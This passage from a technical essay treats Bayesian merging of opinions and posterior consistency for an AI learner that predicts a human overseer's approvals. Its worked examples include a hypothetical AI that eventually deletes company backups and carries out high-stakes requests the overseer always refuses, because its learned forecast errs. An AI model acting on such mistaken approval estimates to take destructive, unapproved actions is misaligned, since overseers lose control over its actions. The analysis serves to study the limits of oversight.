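A grain of truth also limits the learner's total error, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not. One way to measure the error at round t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probability of approval, q, and the learner's, p:

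D_t = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The error is measured in nats and is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. If the real probability is 60% and the learner predicts 80%, the error is about 0.105 nats.

Because P gives every record at least w times its real probability, the likelihood ratio Z_n can never exceed 1/w, a cap that Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, also note. So ln Z_n never exceeds ln(1/w). But ln Z_n is also a sum with one term per round, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the verdict that actually came. Given the record so far, the expected value of the term for round t is D_t. Therefore

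E_Q[D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_n] ≤ ln(1/w)

for every n, where E_Q is an average taken with the real probabilities. The bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

Suppose w is 2^−100, less than one part in 10^30. Then ln(1/w) is about 69 nats. No round has a negative error, so at most about 6,900 rounds can have an expected error above 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance is at most half the divergence, so an error of 0.01 means that the two probabilities differ by at most about seven percentage points. By the same calculation, they differ by more than one point in at most about 350,000 rounds on average. If the overseer follows a fixed rule with no randomness, the learner can give the actual verdict a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times, because each such round at least halves the probability it has given to the record.

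The bound does not restrict when the errors happen, so a long run of accurate predictions does not guarantee that few errors remain. For example, an overseer might follow one rule for a million verdicts and then switch to another. A learner that gave this behaviour a weight of 2^−100 could predict almost perfectly up to the switch and make most of its errors afterwards.

The size of w matters too. A common choice gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^−L, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. If it took a megabyte to describe how a particular person judges outputs, the bound would allow errors above 0.01 in up to about 550 million rounds. The learner might do far better, since much simpler hypotheses may predict the person nearly as well, but the bound does not guarantee this.

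Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction applies the idea to all computable processes, using a mixture that gives some weight to each. As Huttegger and colleagues recount, Solomonoff showed in 1978 that for any computable process, the mixture's predictions of the next symbol converge to the correct probabilities with probability one. However, no program can compute these predictions exactly.

Miller and Sanchirico are not persuaded by countable lists, because there are uncountably many possible processes, and anyone who can name a countable list that contains the right one must already know a great deal before the first verdict. They think most of the learning happens in choosing the list. This seems right for short lists. The list of all computable processes is much easier to defend, but it leads to very small weights, and a learner running on a real computer cannot use all of it.

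### Learners and overseers with limited computing power

Zaffora Blando studies parties whose priors are computable, meaning a program can calculate the probability of any finite record as precisely as we like. Computability alone does not produce agreement. If one party forecasts 1/2 for every verdict and the other forecasts 1/3, both priors are computable, but the forecasts never merge. The parties also need to agree about which streams are typical.

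If the prior is the uniform distribution, no stream has every property to which the prior gives probability one. For any stream, the property "being different from this stream" has probability one, and the stream itself lacks it. A typical stream therefore cannot be defined as one that has all such properties. The theory of algorithmic randomness avoids the problem by counting only properties that can be specified in terms of computability, such as "the share of approvals tends to one half". Under one of its several definitions, a stream is random for a party if no computable betting strategy can win unlimited money on it at odds the party considers fair.

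Zaffora Blando proves that, under most standard definitions of randomness, if every stream that is random for the overseer is also random for the learner, then Q ≪ P, so their forecasts merge. Agreement about random streams is equivalent to absolute continuity or stronger than it, depending on the definition, so the result does not make absolute continuity easier to satisfy. But it makes the condition easier to interpret, as a requirement that the overseer and the learner expect the same long-run regularities in the verdicts.

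The exception is weak 1-randomness, which covers only laws that a finite record can confirm and so excludes even the law of large numbers. Two computable priors can agree about which streams are random in this sense without satisfying absolute continuity. Zaffora Blando leaves open whether such priors must at least come to agree about the next verdict.

Huttegger and colleagues connect randomness to the error bound. They assume that both priors are computable and give every finite record positive probability. If the learner's expected total error is finite, which a grain of truth guarantees, then its actual total error is finite on every stream that is random for Q by Martin-Löf's definition, the best known. These are the only streams on which every such learner has a finite total error. The result identifies individual streams on which learning succeeds, whereas the ln(1/w) bound applies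 to an average over streams.

### When the overseer adapts to the learner

Choosing the list of hypotheses is harder if the overseer reacts to the learner. Suppose the learner is a program, and a contrarian overseer reads each prediction and approves the output exactly when the learner's probability of approval was below 50%. The learner then gives each actual verdict a probability of at most 1/2, and the first n verdicts together at most (1/2)^n. Their real probability is 1 because the overseer follows a fixed rule, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2^n. If the learner had given this overseer a positive weight w, the ratio could never exceed 1/w, so the weight must have been zero. The overseer's rule is easy to compute, so no computable learner can have all computable overseers on its list.

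Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem on repeated games covers players who adapt to each other. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move and plays a best response to their beliefs about the other players' strategies. The theorem requires the real course of play to be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. Play then comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which each player gets within ε of the best result available against the others.

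Each player's beliefs must therefore allow for what the other players will actually do, which is to play best responses to their own beliefs. Some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meet this requirement. In each round of the game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Kalai and Lehrer considered strategies that cooperate until a set date, which may be "never", or until another player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to use some strategy of this kind has a best response of the same kind, so neither player does anything the other had ruled out.

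The economist John Nachbar showed in the mid-1990s that larger classes need not work this way. In Miller and Sanchirico's summary, the best responses to a countable set of strategies may lie outside the set. Two players who each consider only that set could then each choose a strategy the other had ruled out. The contrarian overseer's strategy, for example, is a best response for someone who wants to be unpredictable. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first rich class that contains its own best responses.

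Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein presented such a class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle. One such question is whether a particular program will output "approve" with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

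These random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to approve, and then do the opposite. A definite yes would make it reject and a definite no would make it approve, so both answers would be false. The oracle can instead answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then approves exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

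The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It is countable and includes every computable strategy. It also contains a strategy that acts as a mixture of the whole class, giving each member some positive weight. To find a best response to this mixture, a player has to compare the values of its possible actions. Numerical estimates, however precise, may never reveal whether two actions are exactly tied. The player can instead ask the oracle about a program that picks the first action with probability

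(1 + value of first − value of second)/2

where values lie between 0 and 1. This is above one half exactly when the first action is better. If they are tied, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm. The best response is therefore another program with access to the oracle, and it belongs to the class.

Leike and colleagues focused on players who do not know the rules of the game. A grain of truth is not enough for such players to learn to act well, because a Bayesian player may believe that an untried action is too dangerous and never find out otherwise. Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough to converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

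Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected payoff. In the solution they supply, the mixture strategy gives every player's beliefs about the others, so absolute continuity holds and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. They also extend reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number, which would allow for overseers who give scores or choose among several answers.

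All the players must consult the same oracle, though, so they still share something substantial before play begins. No program can implement the oracle exactly. A program can compute successive approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, but it can't tell how close it has come. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the solution as purely theoretical but suggests that these approximations might lead to practical methods. It also warns that convergence to equilibrium does not imply cooperation. Constant defection is one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two players can learn to predict each other correctly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

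## Agreement on the next judgment only, and what it leaves out

A learner that only has to estimate a fixed approval rate cannot merge strongly with the real process unless its prior gives that exact rate positive probability. But few uses of a learner require forecasting the entire future. Huttegger and colleagues observe that much of machine learning consists of predicting finite batches of data. In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, Kalai and Lehrer (1992) proposed a weaker kind of agreement that covers only the near future, and most later work on learning in games has relied on it. Below, Q is the real process that generates the verdicts.

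### Weak merging

After n verdicts, let d_n(k) be the total variation distance between the learner's forecast of the next k verdicts and their real probabilities. The learner weakly merges with the process if, for every fixed k,

d_n(k) → 0 as n → ∞, with Q-probability one.

k can be as large as we like, but it must stay fixed as n grows. We only need to check k = 1. A forecast of three verdicts is a chain of three forecasts of one verdict, each made after the verdicts before it, and d_n(3) is at most the sum of the expected errors in the chain. If the error on the next verdict goes to zero along the stream, so does the expected error three steps ahead.

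Each new verdict multiplies the likelihood ratio Z_n by a factor equal to the verdict's real probability divided by the probability the learner gave it. Kalai and Lehrer's sufficient condition for the learner to weakly merge with the process is that this factor tends to 1 with Q-probability one. Absolute continuity requires much more, because Z_n itself must converge to a finite value, and a product of infinitely many factors can grow without limit even if the factors tend to 1.

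The converse is slightly weaker. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, weak merging implies only that the factor is very likely to be close to 1 at any late verdict. Suppose the overseer rejects output n with probability 1/n, independently of the other outputs, and the learner always predicts half that, 1/(2n). The gap between the two probabilities is 1/(2n), which shrinks to zero, so they weakly merge. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, so rejections never stop, and each one multiplies Z_n by 2. Weak merging therefore allows a learner to underestimate the probability of a rare event by half forever.

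Counting correct guesses is an even weaker test. If an overseer approves a third of outputs and the learner always estimates a quarter, "reject" is the best guess every time at either rate. The learner therefore makes no more mistakes than someone who knows the real rate, even though its forecasts never improve. Accuracy rates for reward models measure only whether the model ranks the right answer higher, so they do not establish weak merging.

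Developers can't see the real probabilities, but they can check calibration, for example whether the overseer approves about 80% of the outputs to which the learner gave an 80% chance of approval. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, prove that notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration. A single check over all verdicts can miss errors. Suppose an overseer's approval rate alternates between 60% and 70% from one output to the next. A learner that always predicts 65% looks calibrated overall, but a separate check of the odd-numbered outputs reveals the error.

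### A fixed approval rate

Consider an overseer who approves 65% of outputs, independently each time, and a learner that starts out considering every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After a approvals in n verdicts, the learner's probability for the next approval is

(a + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule. By the law of large numbers, a/n tends to 65%, so the prediction does too, and the learner weakly merges with the process. The same argument works for any other fixed rate. At 65%, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points after 1,000 verdicts and 0.15 points after 100,000.

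The learner's forecast of the whole future, like those of QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist, stays at distance 1 from the truth forever. Each verdict narrows the learner's distribution over approval rates, but Bayes' rule never turns a smooth distribution into one with positive weight on a single point. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many rates, so no prior merges strongly with every possible rate.

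Sandroni and Smorodinsky (1999) related the two kinds of merging by how fast errors on the next verdict shrink. If the errors shrink as fast as 1/n, absolute continuity holds and strong merging follows. Absolute continuity in turn implies that the errors shrink at a rate of 1/√n, except at a share of times that tends to zero. Errors that shrink at this slower rate do not guarantee absolute continuity, as Laplace's rule shows.

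### Errors at a vanishing share of times

In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky relaxed the requirement further. Under almost weak merging, the average of the errors d_0(1), d_1(1), ..., d_{n−1}(1) goes to zero with Q-probability one. Equivalently, the share of verdicts on which the error exceeds any fixed tolerance goes to zero. The learner may still make large errors infinitely often, provided they become rare enough.

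The condition for this is much easier to meet than absolute continuity. The likelihood ratio may grow without limit, provided that it grows more slowly than any exponential:

(1/n) ln Z_n → 0, with Q-probability one.

The expected value of ln Z_n is the learner's expected total error in nats, so this condition essentially requires the average error per verdict to approach zero. It is sufficient for almost weak merging, and also necessary if the learner never rules out a record that can occur and the factors that make up Z_n stay bounded. No comparable exact condition was known for weak merging when *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) reviewed these results. That paper calls weak merging "merging" and almost weak merging "weak merging".

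Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, turn the total divergence over the first n verdicts into a bound on the average error over those verdicts. In a simple version that follows from Pinsker's inequality, if the expected total divergence is D nats, the expected average error is at most √(D/(2n)). For Laplace's rule and the overseer with a 65% rate, D is about 3.9 after 10,000 verdicts, so the expected average error is at most 1.4 percentage points.

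A prior can meet Lehrer and Smorodinsky's condition without giving any weight to the exact truth. They show that the prior only needs to be "diffused around" the real process, which means roughly that it gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the process. Suppose the prior gives weight w to processes whose forecasts always stay within ε nats of the real ones. The learner's expected total error over n verdicts is then at most ln(1/w) + εn, so the average is at most ln(1/w)/n + ε. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows. If the prior gives positive weight to such processes for every ε > 0, the average error goes to zero.

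This also allows learners that favour fast computations. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L and divides it by the number of steps the program takes to produce the record. Suppose the overseer follows a fixed rule, and a program of 100 bits needs n² steps to reproduce n verdicts. The learner then gives the record a probability of at least 2^−100/n². Every wrong guess at least halves that probability, so the learner can make at most about 140 wrong guesses in the first million verdicts. This limit keeps rising, by two each time n doubles, but as a share of all verdicts it goes to zero. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the speed prior almost weakly merges with every process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

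### Which overseers a single learner can predict

These conditions compare a learner with one particular process. A developer who does not know the overseer would prefer a single learner that weakly merges with a wide range of possible overseers. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, characterises exactly for which sets of processes such a learner exists.

A conditioning rule sorts all finite records into finitely many classes, for example by the last two verdicts, or by whether the number of verdicts so far is odd or even. A rule fits a process to within ε if the process's probability of approval differs by at most ε between any two records in the same class. Noguchi proves that some prior weakly merges with every process in a set if and only if there is a countable list of conditioning rules with the following property. For every process in the set and every ε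 > 0, some rule on the list fits the process to within ε from some time onwards, with probability one.

The list contains patterns, and the learner estimates the probabilities that go with them. The trivial rule, which puts all records into one class, covers every fixed approval rate. The rules that sort by the last verdict, the last two, and so on cover every overseer whose decisions depend on a fixed number of previous verdicts. A longer list covers every overseer whose classes a program can compute. Each of these sets contains uncountably many processes.

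This is not possible with strong merging. Noguchi cites a result by Daniil Ryabko: if one prior merges strongly with every process in a set, and never rules out a record that can occur, then the set has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close in total variation to each member. Any two different fixed approval rates are a distance of 1 apart, so such a set can include only countably many of them.

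To prove the theorem, Noguchi builds a learner that counts frequencies. It starts with the coarsest rule on the list and predicts from the share of approvals in each class. Once it has enough cases in a class, it splits that class according to the next rule and carries the earlier cases over as a starting sample. The number of cases that it needs before moving to a class of rule i is at least

(i²/2) × (i + ln(c_i / (1 − e^(−2/i²))))

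where c_i is the number of classes in the rule. If rule 10 sorts records by the last ten verdicts, it has 1,024 classes, and the learner waits for 1,043 cases. This is enough to make later frequency errors above 1/i very unlikely. For two possible verdicts, the total probability of such errors at level i is at most 4e^(−i), or about 0.0002 at level 10. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many such errors occur.

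No list of rules covers every overseer. The contrarian overseer, who approves exactly when the learner predicts rejection, rules out both weak merging and a grain of truth. Choosing a list therefore still means making assumptions about the overseer, though much milder ones than strong merging requires.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Weak merging covers any fixed horizon, but a developer would find it more useful to know how far ahead the learner can forecast after a given number of verdicts. For a fixed approval rate, a simple formula gives that horizon.

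Let q be the real rate, and suppose the learner's estimate is off by a small amount e. Its error on the next verdict is then about e²/(2q(1 − q)) nats. After t verdicts, the expected value of e² is about q(1 − q)/t. The rate cancels, and the expected error is about 1/(2t) for any q between 0 and 1. Errors in nats add up along the stream, so the expected divergence over the next k verdicts is about

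1/(2n) + 1/(2(n + 1)) + ... + 1/(2(n + k − 1)) ≈ ½ ln(1 + k/n)

Pinsker's inequality turns this into an upper bound on the average distance. For large n, we can also calculate the average distance itself by approximating the distribution of the number of approvals with bell curves.

| Horizon k | Expected divergence (nats) | Upper bound on average distance | Approximate average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
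| n/100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| n/10 | 0.048 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| n | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 10n | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

After 1,000 verdicts, the learner can forecast the next ten almost as well as someone who knows the true approval rate. Its estimate of the rate is typically off by 1.5 percentage points, which shifts the expected number of approvals among ten outputs by only 0.15, while chance moves the actual number by about 1.5. Over the next 1,000 outputs, the same error shifts the expected number by 15, about as much as chance moves the actual number, so the learner's forecast is clearly worse. More verdicts don't help if the number of outputs to forecast grows in proportion. With the number of verdicts n fixed, the divergence between the two forecasts grows without limit as the number of outputs k increases.

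Real overseers have more than one standard. Suppose the overseer has a separate approval rate for each of 100 equally common kinds of output, and the learner estimates each rate from the verdicts on that kind. Each kind contributes ½ ln(1 + k/n), for a total of 50 ln(1 + k/n). At k = n/100, the total is about 0.5 nats, which is more than the single-rate learner's total at k = n. To get back to 0.005 nats, the horizon k must shrink to n/10,000, or only the next hundred verdicts after a million.

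### An overseer who never approves

Some of the most important facts about an overseer are what they will never allow. Suppose an AI system regularly asks for permission to delete a company's backups, and the overseer always refuses. A learner predicts the overseer's next answer by applying Laplace's rule to these requests alone. After n refusals, it gives approval a probability of 1/(n + 2), which approaches zero as n grows. The learner therefore weakly merges with the real process, in which the probability of approval is zero.

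Its probability for k further refusals is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × ... × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

After 1,000 refusals, the learner gives the next request about a one in a thousand chance of approval. But it gives only a 1,001/2,001 chance, or about one half, that the next 1,000 requests will all be refused. This probability approaches zero as the number of future requests grows, so however many refusals the learner has seen, it remains certain that the overseer will eventually approve a deletion.

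The reason is that a uniform prior gives zero probability to an approval rate of exactly zero. Suppose the learner instead starts with a weight of 0.1 on "never approves" and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over all rates. After n refusals, its probability for "never" is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

The probability that the overseer always refuses is 55% after ten refusals and 99.1% after 1,000. After 1,000, the probability that every future request will be refused is also 99.1%, because all the other hypotheses imply an eventual approval. The chance that the next request is approved falls from one in a thousand to about one in 110,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses the same problem through the classic puzzle of how anyone can learn that all ravens are black after seeing finitely many. Its answer is also a prior that gives the true process positive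 weight, known as a grain of truth.

Most of that confidence comes from the prior, though. A thousand refusals are strong evidence against approval rates well above one in a thousand, but almost no evidence against smaller ones. An overseer who approves one request in 100,000 would still refuse a thousand in a row with 99% probability. The learner favors "never" because its prior put a tenth of the total weight on that hypothesis and very little on the tiny rates. If the prior weight on "never" were one in a million, the learner would need about a million refusals to give it a probability of 50%. So somebody has to decide in advance which absolute prohibitions deserve substantial weight.

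### When the exceptions are the important cases

Almost weak merging guarantees even less, because it allows large errors on a share of verdicts that shrinks to zero. High-stakes requests are usually rare, so the errors may fall on exactly those requests.

Suppose the overseer approves every routine output, but outputs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are high-stakes requests, which the overseer always refuses. The learner doesn't distinguish the two kinds and applies Laplace's rule to the whole record. Its error on routine outputs goes to zero, and high-stakes requests make up a vanishing share of the stream, so its average error also goes to zero. The learner almost weakly merges with the process. Yet when output 1,048,576 comes up, the learner has seen only 20 refusals in more than a million verdicts. It gives a refusal a chance of about one in 50,000, although the overseer is certain to refuse.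 It makes the same mistake at every later high-stakes request, each time giving a refusal a lower chance.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm the errors do. If the harm from each error is capped, the average harm per verdict still goes to zero, although the total keeps growing. If each error does twice as much harm as the one before, so that an error on output 1,024 does 1,024 units of harm, the average never falls below one unit per verdict.

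A stricter bound on the likelihood ratio Z_n does not remove the problem if the bound can still grow without limit. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the overseer approves everything, and the learner predicts this correctly except at a sparse series of times, when it assigns approval a probability of only 50%. Z_n doubles at each of these times. However slowly the bound grows, we can space these times far enough apart to keep Z_n below it, and the errors still never end. Only a fixed bound would stop them, and a grain of truth provides one.

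Noguchi's learner does better if some rule on its list separates the high-stakes requests, because it then weakly merges with the process and its error on those requests must also shrink to zero. But this could take a very long time. If the tenth rule is the first to separate them, the learner starts the new class with about a thousand carried-over cases, nearly all routine approvals. It would need roughly as many high-stakes refusals before it gave refusal the higher probability. If high-stakes requests come at outputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the thousandth comes at an output number about 300 digits long.

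### Discounting the future

Players in a repeated game usually discount future payoffs, so what happens very late hardly affects their decisions. Noguchi argues that information about the infinite future is therefore of no use to them, and that weak merging is enough for them to learn to play a Nash equilibrium. In related work, Noguchi constructs priors that lead players close to equilibrium in any repeated game where everyone sees every move, provided the players respond to their forecasts in a smooth, nearly optimal way.

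The argument can be made precise. Suppose a system receives a payoff between 0 and 1 with each verdict, and each later payoff counts δ times as much as the one before it, with the weights scaled to add up to one. The next K payoffs have a total weight of 1 − δ^K, and everything after them has a weight of δ^K. For any plan, the value under the learner's forecast therefore differs from the real value by at most

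d_n(K) + δ^K

A system that picks the plan with the highest forecast value loses at most twice this bound, if the bound holds for both the chosen plan and the best one. With δ = 0.99, payoffs more than 459 verdicts ahead have a total weight below 0.01. If the learner estimates a single fixed rate and has seen 45,900 verdicts, then K is n/100 and the average distance is about 0.03. The bound is then about 0.04, and the loss is at most about 0.08.

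Weak merging makes the bound small only for the plan the system follows. Noguchi gives an example in which a player can learn to predict the opponents only after repeating one action for a certain number of rounds. A player who stops earlier may never learn to predict them, so forecasts for untried plans can stay wrong.

*Learning the ergodic decomposition* notes that an agent whose beliefs almost weakly merge with the truth will act nearly optimally if it is patient enough. A very patient agent cares about its average payoff over a long time, and errors on a vanishing share of occasions hardly affect that average. An impatient agent isn't protected in this way, because a single error may fall within the short period it cares about.

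Irreversible harm undermines both arguments. Averaging works only if a mistake does a limited amount of harm once, but an irreversible mistake can lower every later payoff. The discounting bound remains true, but it measures the wrong thing if people care about the harm no matter when it happens. A discount factor δ of 0.99 per verdict gives almost no weight to anything 1,000 verdicts away, which a busy system could reach in a few minutes. Raising δ to 0.999999 extends the horizon to 4.6 million verdicts, but the learner would then need about 460 million verdicts for the same accuracy.

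The two measures can differ widely, as the request to delete backups shows. To save the overseer's time, suppose the system draws a verdict at random from the learner's forecast and deletes the backups if the draw is "approve". The overseer reviews every request later and always says no, so the learner keeps updating. After n refusals, the chance of a deletion at the next request is 1/(n + 2). By the same product as before, the chance of no deletion in the next k requests is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This goes to zero as k grows, so the system eventually deletes the backups with probability one. If the deletion costs one unit per request from then on, its expected discounted cost with δ = 0.99 is only about 100/n, which is 0.01 after 10,000 refusals and 0.0001 after a million. By the discounted measure, the system keeps getting safer, even though the deletion remains certain. With the prior weight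 of 0.1 on "never approves", however, the chance that the system ever deletes the backups is about 0.9% after 1,000 refusals.

A system that acted only when the learner considered approval more likely than not would never delete the backups in this example. In the doubling example, it would still carry out every high-stakes request after the first few, because the learner is almost certain that the overseer will approve them, and the overseer never does. Discounting gives little warning there either. The high-stakes request at output 1,048,576 comes more than half a million verdicts after the previous one, and it has almost no weight in the system's decisions until the last few hundred verdicts before it.

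## Priors that include the truth and still fail to find it

In the backup example, a prior weight of 0.1 on "never approves" was enough for the learner to discover the rule. A developer seldom knows which hypotheses to give that much weight. Spreading the prior over everything plausible works when the learner is estimating a fixed approval rate, but with richer sets of hypotheses, a learner can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still become certain of something false.

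Each hypothesis here describes a possible overseer, and the posterior is the learner's distribution over hypotheses after updating on the record. The posterior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it goes to 1 as the record grows, with probability one. Whether the posterior is consistent depends heavily on what counts as a neighbourhood.

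### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob, whose martingale theorem underlies the standard proof of merging, proved in 1949 that a Bayesian is certain, before seeing any data, that they will find the truth. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the proof that Doob only outlined. Suppose that the observations are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, and that different hypotheses imply different distributions. Then for any prior, the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis in some set that has prior probability one.

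To see why, take any region B of the hypotheses. The learner's probability for B is a martingale, so it converges, and its limit is the probability the learner would give B after seeing the whole infinite stream. The long-run frequencies in that stream identify the true hypothesis, so the limit is 1 if the true hypothesis lies in B and 0 otherwise.

This argument uses the learner's own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular truth to which the prior gives probability zero. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on one distribution. Doob's theorem still applies, but if any other distribution is the true one, the learner stays wrong however much data it sees.

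Miller replies that a bad prior doesn't count against the theorem. If a hypothesis consists of finitely many numbers, we can choose a prior that spreads over all their possible values, and the exceptions then have zero volume. But Miller concedes that we still cannot tell whether a given truth is an exception. Whether this matters depends on where the truth comes from. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature draws the truth from a known distribution, but not if the truth is fixed and the prior is chosen for convenience. A developer with one particular overseer is usually in the second situation.

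Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that, when the approval rate is fixed, the posterior is consistent at a given rate exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around that rate. The same holds for any finite number of grades.

Doob's theorem also requires every observation to follow the same distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) shows that a theorem of this type can fail for independent observations whose distributions differ. For example, suppose the overseer whose initial leniency fades approves output m with probability 1/2 + c/m, and the learner wants to know c. By Kakutani's theorem, any two values of c give distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so the learner can't determine c even from an infinite stream of verdicts. The learner's predictions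 still become accurate, because the effect of c shrinks as m grows.

### Freedman's example

With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can give every neighbourhood of the truth positive probability and still produce a posterior that converges to the wrong distribution. Diaconis and Freedman describe such a prior, which Freedman constructed in 1963. The outcomes are the positive integers, and the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

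This translates exactly into approvals and rejections if each outcome is the number of outputs up to and including the next rejection. The geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 then describes an overseer who rejects each output independently with probability 1/4, and so approves 75%. The one with parameter 3/4 describes an overseer who approves 25%.

One prior that fails in this way gives half its weight to the strict overseer, who approves 25% of outputs, and divides the other half among "capped" overseers. Capped overseer k approves each output with probability 75%, except that it always rejects after k approvals in a row. Its weight is proportional to 2^(−2^k). A neighbourhood here restricts the probabilities of finitely many outcomes. Capped overseers with a high enough k give those outcomes the same probabilities as the true overseer does, so every neighbourhood of the truth has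 positive prior probability.

Suppose the first 400 verdicts contain 300 approvals and 100 rejections, and the longest run of approvals is 17, which is typical. This record is 3^200 (about 2^317) times less probable under the strict overseer than under the true one. But the run of 17 rules out every cap below 17, and the remaining capped overseers have a total prior weight of only about 2^(−131,072). The learner therefore assigns almost all its probability to the strict overseer, which approves 25% of outputs, even though 75% of the verdicts so far were approvals.

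More verdicts make the failure worse. The longest run grows like the logarithm of the number of verdicts n, so the exponent in the remaining weight grows roughly like n^2.4, while the evidence against the strict overseer grows only in proportion to n. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior gives probability zero to the overseer who approves exactly 75% with no cap.

If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the hypotheses in a small enough neighbourhood of the truth all give every outcome close to its true probability, so they fit the data nearly as well as the truth does. But when there are infinitely many outcomes, even a small neighbourhood leaves the probabilities of rare outcomes unrestricted. Those outcomes eventually occur, and they can rule out the hypotheses near the truth one after another.

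Nobody would choose these weights in practice, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians said the same about the 1963 prior. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) gives a less contrived failure. It starts from a "tail-free" prior, the simplest of which works like breaking a stick at random points. The length of the first piece is the probability of outcome 1, the length of the next piece broken from the remainder is the probability of outcome 2, and so on. Such priors are consistent whatever the truth is, but a mixture of a tail-free prior and extra weight on one particular distribution can be inconsistent. Extra weight of this kind let the learner discover that an overseer never approves deleting backups. It was harmless there because the only unknown was a single approval rate, but in a richer problem it can prevent the learner from discovering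 something else.

Freedman proved in 1965 that inconsistency is also the rule in a topological sense. The pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a "meagre" set, which is a countable union of sets so sparse that none fills even a small region. For a while this persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many unknowns. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) argues that the result shows only that a condition on the prior is missing. That seems right, because we can approximate any prior on the integers as closely as we like by a tail-free one that is consistent everywhere.

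Diaconis and Freedman also show that, under mild continuity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when anyone with any other prior is sure that the two parties' forecasts will merge in a weak sense, which for streams of approvals and rejections is weak merging. Someone who believes in the uncapped 75% overseer is sure that their forecasts will not merge with those of Freedman's kind of learner.

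### A default noise model that takes over

The 1963 prior was built to fail, but Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example uses a method that a practising statistician had proposed. Suppose the overseer gives each output a numerical score equal to a fixed leniency θ plus a random error. The learner must estimate θ when the error distribution is unknown, except that it is symmetric around zero. It gives θ a bell-shaped prior and the error distribution a Dirichlet-process prior, which can accommodate errors of any shape. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) credits the Dirichlet-process prior with making Bayesian inference practical for problems of this kind. This prior starts from a default curve, here the Cauchy curve, which has a single peak and heavy tails.

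For some error distributions, the learner's estimate never settles. These distributions have three peaks, the highest at zero and one on either side. If the true θ is 0, the estimate after many scores is close to some number γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half. The plain average of the scores would have converged to θ.

The prior produces only distributions concentrated on separate points, so it treats a score it has not seen before as a fresh draw from the default curve. Real scores on a continuous scale never repeat exactly. In effect, then, the learner estimates θ as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, however much evidence there is that they don't. (It also considers that two scores might be mirror images around θ, but for these error distributions that has almost no influence.) The weight it gives to a value of θ is proportional to

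1/[1 + (x1 − θ)²] × 1/[1 + (x2 − θ)²] × ... × 1/[1 + (xn − θ)²]

where x1, ..., xn are the scores. Diaconis and Freedman explain the failure with a simplified case in which every error is either a or −a, and then smooth it into a proper curve. For a = 2, the expression peaks at about 1.73 and −1.73. After 100 scores split evenly between the two sides, it is about five billion times larger at either peak than at the true value of 0. Each surplus score on one side then multiplies the odds in favour of that side's peak by about 14. Random surpluses keep changing sign, so the estimate jumps back and forth forever.

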